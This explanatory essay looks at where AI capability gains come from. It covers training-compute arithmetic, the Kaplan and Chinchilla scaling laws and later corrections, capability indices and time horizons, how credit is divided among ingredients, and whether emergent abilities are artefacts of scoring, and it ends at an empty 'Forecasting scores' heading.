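# Does AI capability keep improving with scale, and where do the gains come from?

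## Scale, its ingredients, and how gains are credited

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is how many it has. Over the past several years, AI companies have built larger models, trained them on more text and used far more computation. The models have become much better at writing, programming, mathematics and other work. People often call the whole process "scaling", although developers also cleaned their data, revised their training methods, let models reason at length before answering, and connected them to tools such as web browsers. So it is an open question how much of the improvement came from scale, and whether further scaling will keep improving the models.

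Forecasters need to know where gains come from because each source has its own cost and limit. Larger models cost more to train and to use, and their growth depends on money and chip production. For those reasons, Redwood Research, in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), expected growth in training compute to slow by perhaps 2029. Better data takes labour or money to acquire, and a developer can run short of text worth adding. Longer reasoning makes each question more expensive to answer. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, works most easily where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but cautioned that all three are weighted towards programming and mathematics.

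In November 2026, there was disagreement about why the AI company Anthropic's models had begun improving faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that its models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up, with a lot of uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggested that Anthropic may have had the same one-off boost from RL that roughly doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If METR is right, better models help to build better models and the pace could rise again, whereas nostalgebraist's explanation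 gives no particular reason to expect another increase.

### From pretraining to a working system

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a useful example of the stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

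Researchers measure the arithmetic involved in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and call the total training compute. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three and a half times as much. The phrase "more compute" is ambiguous because doubling the parameters takes the same compute as doubling the tokens, but the two may not bring the same benefit.

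Post-training is all the training after pre-training. The developer fine-tunes the base model on examples of good answers and applies RL to produce an assistant such as the public version of GPT-4o. OpenAI later used much more RL to train o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Redwood Research takes o1 to have the same base model as GPT-4o, so comparing the two comes close to showing how one base model performs before and after the additional RL.

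There is some disagreement about what this stage does. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes prompting, fine-tuning and RL as ways to elicit abilities latent in the base model. If RL does nothing more, its gains might run out once developers have elicited those abilities. Redwood Research lists this as an open question.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce answers once it is in use. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model that writes ten times as many tokens of reasoning needs about ten times the compute for the same question. Most working systems also have a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the output goes into the context window, the text the model can use at one time. The model then generates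 its next step. None of this requires changing the parameters, although developers often train models to use tools well.

### Three yardsticks

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error when it predicts the next token of unseen text. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92, using natural logarithms. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and the perplexity in this example is 2.5, as though the model were guessing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Loss cannot reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers call the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data the irreducible loss, and nobody knows how large it is.

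Loss does not measure progress made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the RL stage at all. According to figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o1, at 0.876, but scores only 137. The later o3 reached 149 at nearly the same loss as GPT-4o, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to RL.

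Anthropic's index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit above should score about 73%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results together, which in the original study meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This allows researchers to compare models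 that never took the same test.

The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call one model "15% more capable" than another. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores also differ slightly between versions of the index, with o3 at 149 on Anthropic's and about 147 on Epoch AI's own.

A more basic weakness is that the ECI combines every ability into one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. A developer that concentrates on programming could therefore raise its models' ECI without improving their other abilities much.

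The time horizon has a more concrete unit, the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR. Engineers are timed on each task, usually with about four attempts per task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. When too few succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, as it did for 29% of the 228 tasks in a later version. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. Analysts fit a curve of each model's success rate against human time and find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The AI's own running time doesn't affect the result. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

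However, the same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that moves through the 2-to-30-minute range can appear to leap ahead when it has improved only modestly.

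ECI and time horizon largely move together. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is reassuring about the overall direction, but it doesn't help much in working out where the gains come from, because both are measured on finished systems that already combine the effects of pretraining, RL and reasoning.

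### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests, such as 10 points in mathematics and 5 points in programming, are hard to compare directly. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts them in a common unit by converting them into training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model as efficiently as possible with compute *C*, then adds an improvement, such as access to a search engine, that raises its score. If an equally well-trained model would need compute *C′* to reach the new score without the improvement, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. For example, the gain is 5 if reaching that score without the search engine would take five times as much training compute.

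One case that Davidson and colleagues examine is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train as Toolformer. The gain from tool use is therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, since a model without tools would have to be even larger than GPT-3 to match Toolformer. The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues used other groups' published results and ran no experiments of their own.

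A gain on one test is also a poor guide to the gain on another. By the same method, InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language tests. For some improvements, the ratio may not exist. A search engine can give a model this morning's weather, for example, which no amount of pretraining can do.

A method's compute-equivalent gain also changes with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM and found that the transformer's gain grew nearly fourfold as they set a lower target loss. They therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, so a claim that some method is "worth 10×" is incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

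### Why credit has no unique division

Suppose a small and a large model take the same test, each with and without tools. The numbers here are invented.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 40% |
| Large model | 30% | 70% |

The score rises by 50 points from the small model alone to the large model with tools. If the developer enlarges the model first, size adds 10 points and tools add the other 40. If the developer adds tools first, they add 20 points and size adds the other 30. Both calculations are correct, so which ingredient appears to matter more depends on the order in which they are added.

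The reason is that the ingredients help each other. Size alone brings 10 points, tools alone bring 20, and the remaining 20 appear only when both are present. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each ingredient's gain over the two orders in which they can be added, and so credits size with 20 points and tools with 30. This splits the shared 20 points equally, which is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that it is the true division. A developer deciding what to do next needs to know the gain from their current starting point rather than the average. If they already have the large model, adding tools brings 40 points.

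Even how large the apparent interaction between model size and tools is depends on whether their separate gains are added or multiplied. Adding them in percentage points predicts a combined score of 50%, which is 20 points below the actual 70%. Multiplying them, with a factor of 1.5 for size and 2 for tools, predicts 60%, which halves the apparent interaction.

Real ingredients can increase or reduce each other's gains. Davidson and colleagues note that asking a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more, as in the invented table. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes to architecture and training gained less together than their separate effects predicted. Multiplying the separate compute-equivalent gains predicted a 21.7× improvement, but the combined changes delivered 7.9×.

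Some forecasts multiply one trend by another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines growth in compute, better pretraining methods and post-training improvements into progress equivalent to more than 30 times as much compute each year. Redwood Research multiplies 3.5 for compute by 4.5 for algorithms to get about 16. Such products may summarize the past well enough, when all the factors grew at once, but they are much less reliable for predicting what happens if one factor stalls, because the others may have depended on it.

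### What each kind of evidence can isolate

Controlled experiments come closest to filling in all four cells of the table. Researchers train models that differ in one respect, or run an ablation, removing or reverting one component to measure what it contributed. The models are usually small. The transformers in the scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than large commercial models, and their results suggest that some gains change as models grow. Switching tools on and off, or varying reasoning time, is practical even on full-sized models, but the model keeps whatever training prepared it to benefit from them. Theory can hold everything else equal by assumption, but experiments have to check its predictions about how loss should fall with size or data.

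Comparisons of released models cover the systems people use, but they measure the total gain far better than its parts, because usually only two of the four cells are visible, the old product and the new one. Companies' internal records can fill some of the gaps. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) could study the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on one fixed dataset only because OpenAI chose to publish them. Those losses separate the effect of pretraining from that of later stages, but they don't separate the effects of the compute, data and design that went into pretraining. Companies also control what outsiders may repeat. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version of its report.

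If much larger models still make the same error, increasing size alone probably does not fix it over that range, though a tool or a different training method might. Cost accounts can show whether a developer could afford to repeat a gain, but not what caused it.

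## What the theory of scaling predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to size, data or compute. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

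*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *E* the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, while A and B set their overall size. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the losses of trained models, so they describe one kind of text and one way of training, and better data or a better model design would change them.

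### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

About 0.08 of the loss is due to limited model size and 0.16 to limited data. The table gives the same calculation for larger models and more text.

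| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10× | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.86 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |

Ten times the parameters saves about 0.045 and ten times the tokens saves about 0.078, for the same compute.

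Returns diminish because every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the size term by the same factor, 10^−0.34 or about 0.46. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.045, the next by 0.021 and the one after that by 0.009. The formula predicts that larger models will always improve, but all future increases in size together can lower the loss by at most 0.083, the size term's whole contribution. With 1.4 trillion tokens, no model could get below a loss of about 1.85, however large it was. A 70-billion-parameter model could not get below 1.77, however much text it trained on. Getting past both limits requires a larger model and more text.

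The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute. Making the model 1% larger then means using about 1% fewer tokens, which lowers the size term by α% of itself and raises the data term by β% of itself. The best division is where these changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla, the left side is 0.028 and the right side is 0.046. The published constants therefore imply that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text, which was an early sign of a problem with the constants.

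### Kaplan's advice and Hoffmann's

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The shape of the network mattered much less. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss.

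Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. They estimated that, for training compute *C*, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Several developers built models this way. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and MT-NLG had 530 billion, yet each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

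Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any of their training runs reached at each level of compute. They also trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss. Lastly, they fitted the formula above. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. At Chinchilla's scale, this came to about 20 tokens per parameter.

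They tested the advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, about 190 times the largest budget in their fixed-budget experiments. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. By the formula, Gopher's limited size added 0.05 to its loss and its limited data added 0.25. The formula also predicts that a model with 35 billion parameters, trained on 700 billion tokens, would have matched Gopher's loss with less than a third of the compute.

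This was good evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, though comparing two large models cannot determine the exact exponent. Precision matters less here because the loss changes slowly near the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

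Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so the learning rate had barely fallen in their shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made training on less text look worse than it was.

Later experiments found other causes. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced Kaplan's method and got an exponent of 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting it to 0.73. They then changed one thing at a time:

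- Counting the compute in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70.
- Shortening the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Small models had been spending much of their training in warmup.
- Matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run, as Hoffmann's explanation required, lowered it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the learning rate and other training settings for each model size lowered it to 0.52, even with no fall in the learning rate at all.

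On a second dataset, the final exponent was 0.50. Porian and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's result without making the change that Hoffmann said produced it, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the difference to Kaplan's team not counting embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network works with. These make up a much larger share of tiny models than of large ones, and Kaplan's models had as few as 768 other parameters. Leaving them out makes small models appear smaller, so the best size seems to rise faster with compute. Pearce and Song generated artificial results from the Chinchilla formula, applied Kaplan's count over Kaplan's range of sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters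 counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

### Errors in the Chinchilla constants

Hoffmann's formula had a problem of its own. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published graph, then fitted the formula again. They got:

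L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues found two errors. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, making the results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error ranges as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

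With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, of which 0.082 is due to limited model size and 0.075 to limited data. The total has barely changed, but the loss attributed to limited data has halved, so a formula can predict the total well and still be wrong about how much comes from each cause. Ten times the parameters would now lower the loss by 0.045 and ten times the tokens by 0.043, so the apparent advantage of adding data disappears. The two sides of the condition for dividing compute optimally are also nearly equal, at 0.028 and 0.027, so 20 tokens per parameter is about right.

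Under the corrected formula, if a developer divides total compute *C* in the best way, the loss above *E* falls as C^−0.178. Ten times the compute removes about a third of this loss, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the optimal ratio is still about 20 tokens per parameter whether they use the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper or recalculate them with the standard formula. The two sets of counts differ for all 50 models, by up to 15%. Adding the same number of parameters to every model changed the fit more, moving α from 0.20 to 0.48 over the range they tried. This is consistent with Pearce and Song's explanation of Kaplan's error.

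Schaeffer and colleagues kept the formula itself, however, and its form may be slightly wrong. Because the formula adds separate terms for size and data, ten times the tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The gains could then be divided between size and data in only one way, unlike the gains from size and tools in the earlier example. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the terms are separate, using two large sets of training runs at Meta, and found that extra data helps larger models more. They raised the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power, which restores the kind of interaction that Kaplan's original formula had.

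This change cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on three large runs held out of the fit, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on large runs from the other dataset. For a loss of about 2, a 5% error is 0.1, which is more than the whole size term in the worked example. The two formulas differ much more on the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and the gap reaches a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest models. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore well supported near Chinchilla's scale but much less certain far above it.

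### Why loss might follow a power law

A power law can describe how loss falls with scale without explaining why. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the causes as poorly understood and lists at least three competing explanations. These differ on whether a better architecture could make loss fall faster with scale or only lower it by a fixed proportion.

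Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, give a geometric explanation of why loss falls as models grow. Real examples vary in only *d* independent ways, where *d* is far smaller than the number of raw values that describe each example. Suppose a model with *N* parameters can divide the space of examples into about *N* regions and fit a straight-line approximation in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line approximation grows with the square of the width, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

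In this theory, the data determines the slope, and a better architecture can only lower the loss by a constant factor. The theory is hard to test on language because *d* is hard to measure independently. Hoffmann's α of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, but Kaplan's exponent for size, 0.076, implies about 53. Much of the difference arises because Kaplan's formula has no *E*.

A power law can also come from how often patterns occur. Suppose text contains many patterns, a few common and most rare, and a model learns the common ones first. If the patterns' frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss from the patterns the model hasn't yet learned. The slope again depends on the text.

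*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) distinguishes two cases when either model size or data is increased. If the resource being increased is the scarce one, the exponent depends on the data, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. If that resource is already plentiful and the other is fixed, the remaining gain should shrink with an exponent of 1, whatever the data. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for size and 0.54 for data in MIST, a family of chemistry models, and concludes that data is the main bottleneck. The exponents for language are about a third, which suggests that both size and data were still scarce in Hoffmann's experiments.

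Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes the slope of the scaling law to the network's architecture. A language model represents each token with a fixed number of values, called its width, but it has to represent many more features of text than that. The features therefore overlap and interfere, and Liu derives a loss from this interference that falls as 1/width. A second part of the loss falls as 1/depth, because successive layers average out each other's errors. The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width. If depth and width grow together, both parts of the loss fall as N^(−1/3), an exponent close to the fitted α of 0.35. A network that stored features differently might have a steeper slope.

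Both kinds of explanation could be partly right. According to the blog post *scaling laws*, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent from statistics of the text alone, regardless of architecture, but architecture should still matter when model size is the limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which is some evidence that architecture can affect the slope, though it comes only from small models.

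### When data is limited

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new, as it was in Hoffmann's runs. Once a developer has used all the suitable text, there are no new tokens to add to *D*, and the loss levels off towards E + B/D^β as the model gets larger. The theory of the two situations predicts that the loss would level off faster than in the formula, because the remaining gain from size would shrink as 1/N instead of N^−0.34.

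A model that trains on the same text many times can also overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of that text that do not help elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that avoiding this takes at least 5,000 × N^0.74 different tokens for a model with N parameters, so a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* describes later work in which repeated text becomes predictably less useful, until adding parameters is a better use of compute.

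Kaplan's scaling laws conflict with each other at large scale. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing the amount of training text roughly as C^0.27, where C is training compute, but avoiding overfitting would require C^0.54. With enough compute, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this happens at about 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that models might by then have learned all the reliable information in text. GPT-4 used over 20 times that much compute by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI's later base models reached still lower losses. Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation avoids the conflict because it calls for increasing text much faster as compute grows.

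### Why small fits extrapolate badly

The constants in a scaling law can compensate for each other. A high loss floor *E* with a steep exponent can give almost the same curve as a low *E* with a shallow exponent over the range of the experiments, but the curves separate beyond that range. With the corrected constants, total loss falls roughly as C^−0.057 when loss is near 2.7, which matches Kaplan's exponent for compute. By the time loss reaches Chinchilla's 1.97, the slope has flattened to about 0.014, because most of the remaining loss is *E*. A researcher who saw only the first part of the curve could easily mistake it for a power law with no floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats scaling laws as local descriptions rather than universal theorems.

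Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this matters. They took four published sets of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way, and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this came from poor searching, since the standard procedure had missed the best fit by 2% to 180%. But better searching does not remove the problem, as two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75 in an artificial example.

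Choices made before the fitting add further uncertainty. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that differences in formula, training and fitting could lead to significantly different conclusions. Many papers also left out details needed to repeat the work. A forecast that extends a scaling law by a factor of several hundred should therefore give a range of curves, possibly a very wide one.

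### Tasks, post-training and use

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only pretraining loss, so it would not account for post-training, reasoning time or tools. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss improves performance on useful tasks, and warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability.

The Chinchilla formula also leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train smaller models on far more text than that, because smaller models take less compute to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds this compute to the formula. In one of its examples, a 7-billion-parameter model trains on 276 billion tokens and then processes 200 billion tokens in use. A 5.4-billion-parameter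 model reaches the same loss if it trains on 367 billion tokens. The smaller model takes slightly more compute to train, but its total compute for training and use is 2.6% lower, and the difference grows as people use the model more.

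## Whether better prediction becomes useful ability

Pretraining loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular task. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%, its loss on those tokens falls by about 2.2, but its overall loss falls by only 0.002. For comparison, making Chinchilla ten times larger would lower its loss by about 0.045. A model could therefore learn arithmetic quite suddenly without a visible change in its loss curve.

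### The claim that abilities emerge

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They gathered dozens of examples. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing.

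A larger model may succeed at a task that smaller models have all failed. For example, Word in Context tests whether a model can tell when a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed at every size, and its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which predicts text in one direction only. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, without the design change they had suggested.

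The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, however. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower it, and LLaMA-13B did beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and less than a tenth of the parameters.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has *L* steps, a model gets each right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole task right is about *p^L*. For a task with 20 steps:

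| Success on each step | Average correct steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, but the success rate on the whole task rises about 70-fold. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 1% success rate will probably get nothing right on a 50-question test, so it appears to lack the ability completely.

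Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. Scores on longer answers jumped with model size when the whole answer had to be right, but improved gradually when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice.

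### What scoring leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of emergence were artefacts, not that abilities never emerge. Even where they are right, the jump can matter in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum or a working program has little use for 18 correct steps out of 20, so going from 12% to 82% makes a real difference to them. Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring objection. On six emergent tasks, they found that loss improved while scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

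*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that scoring does not fully explain sudden gains in ability. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tasks, whatever their size. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in both languages, models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues also scored the two exams by the probability of the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. This probability can rise gradually, but it stayed flat until about the same loss.

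A third measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. But it can improve without any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random one averages 1.5, while a model that spreads its confidence evenly gets 0.75. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, so some of that smooth improvement may only have been less overconfident guessing.

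Other criticisms are weaker. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that Schaeffer and colleagues set a very strict threshold for counting a result as emergent, but the 92% figure comes from a hand-labelled list that did not use that threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though only in small models. Scoring explains the arithmetic results well but the exam results much less well.

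### The shapes that task scores follow

As models improve, their scores on a task can follow at least four kinds of curve:

- Steady gain: on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an event, scores in Du and colleagues' experiments rose from the start as loss fell.
- Late jump: on the word problems in GSM8K, scores stayed flat until loss reached about 2.2, then climbed.
- Levelling off: the best models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.
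- Decline: when asked to end a famous quotation with a different word, larger models have sometimes been more likely to give the familiar ending.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. Some of the other 28 tasks also showed improvement, but it was sudden or noisy. The rest showed no trend, a rise and fall, or a decline.

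The shape of the trend also depends on how the experiment is set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA moved up and down in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another, which was tested with a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Irregular results like these are weak evidence about the underlying ability.

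Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason multiple-choice scores are erratic. Suppose more training raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a wrong option from 1% to 5%. The model is better at predicting the right answer, but it now chooses the wrong one. On a benchmark of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute for about 90% of questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the wrong options, the share fell to 40%. Predicting such scores therefore also requires predicting the probabilities that models will give the wrong options.

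### Forecasting scores

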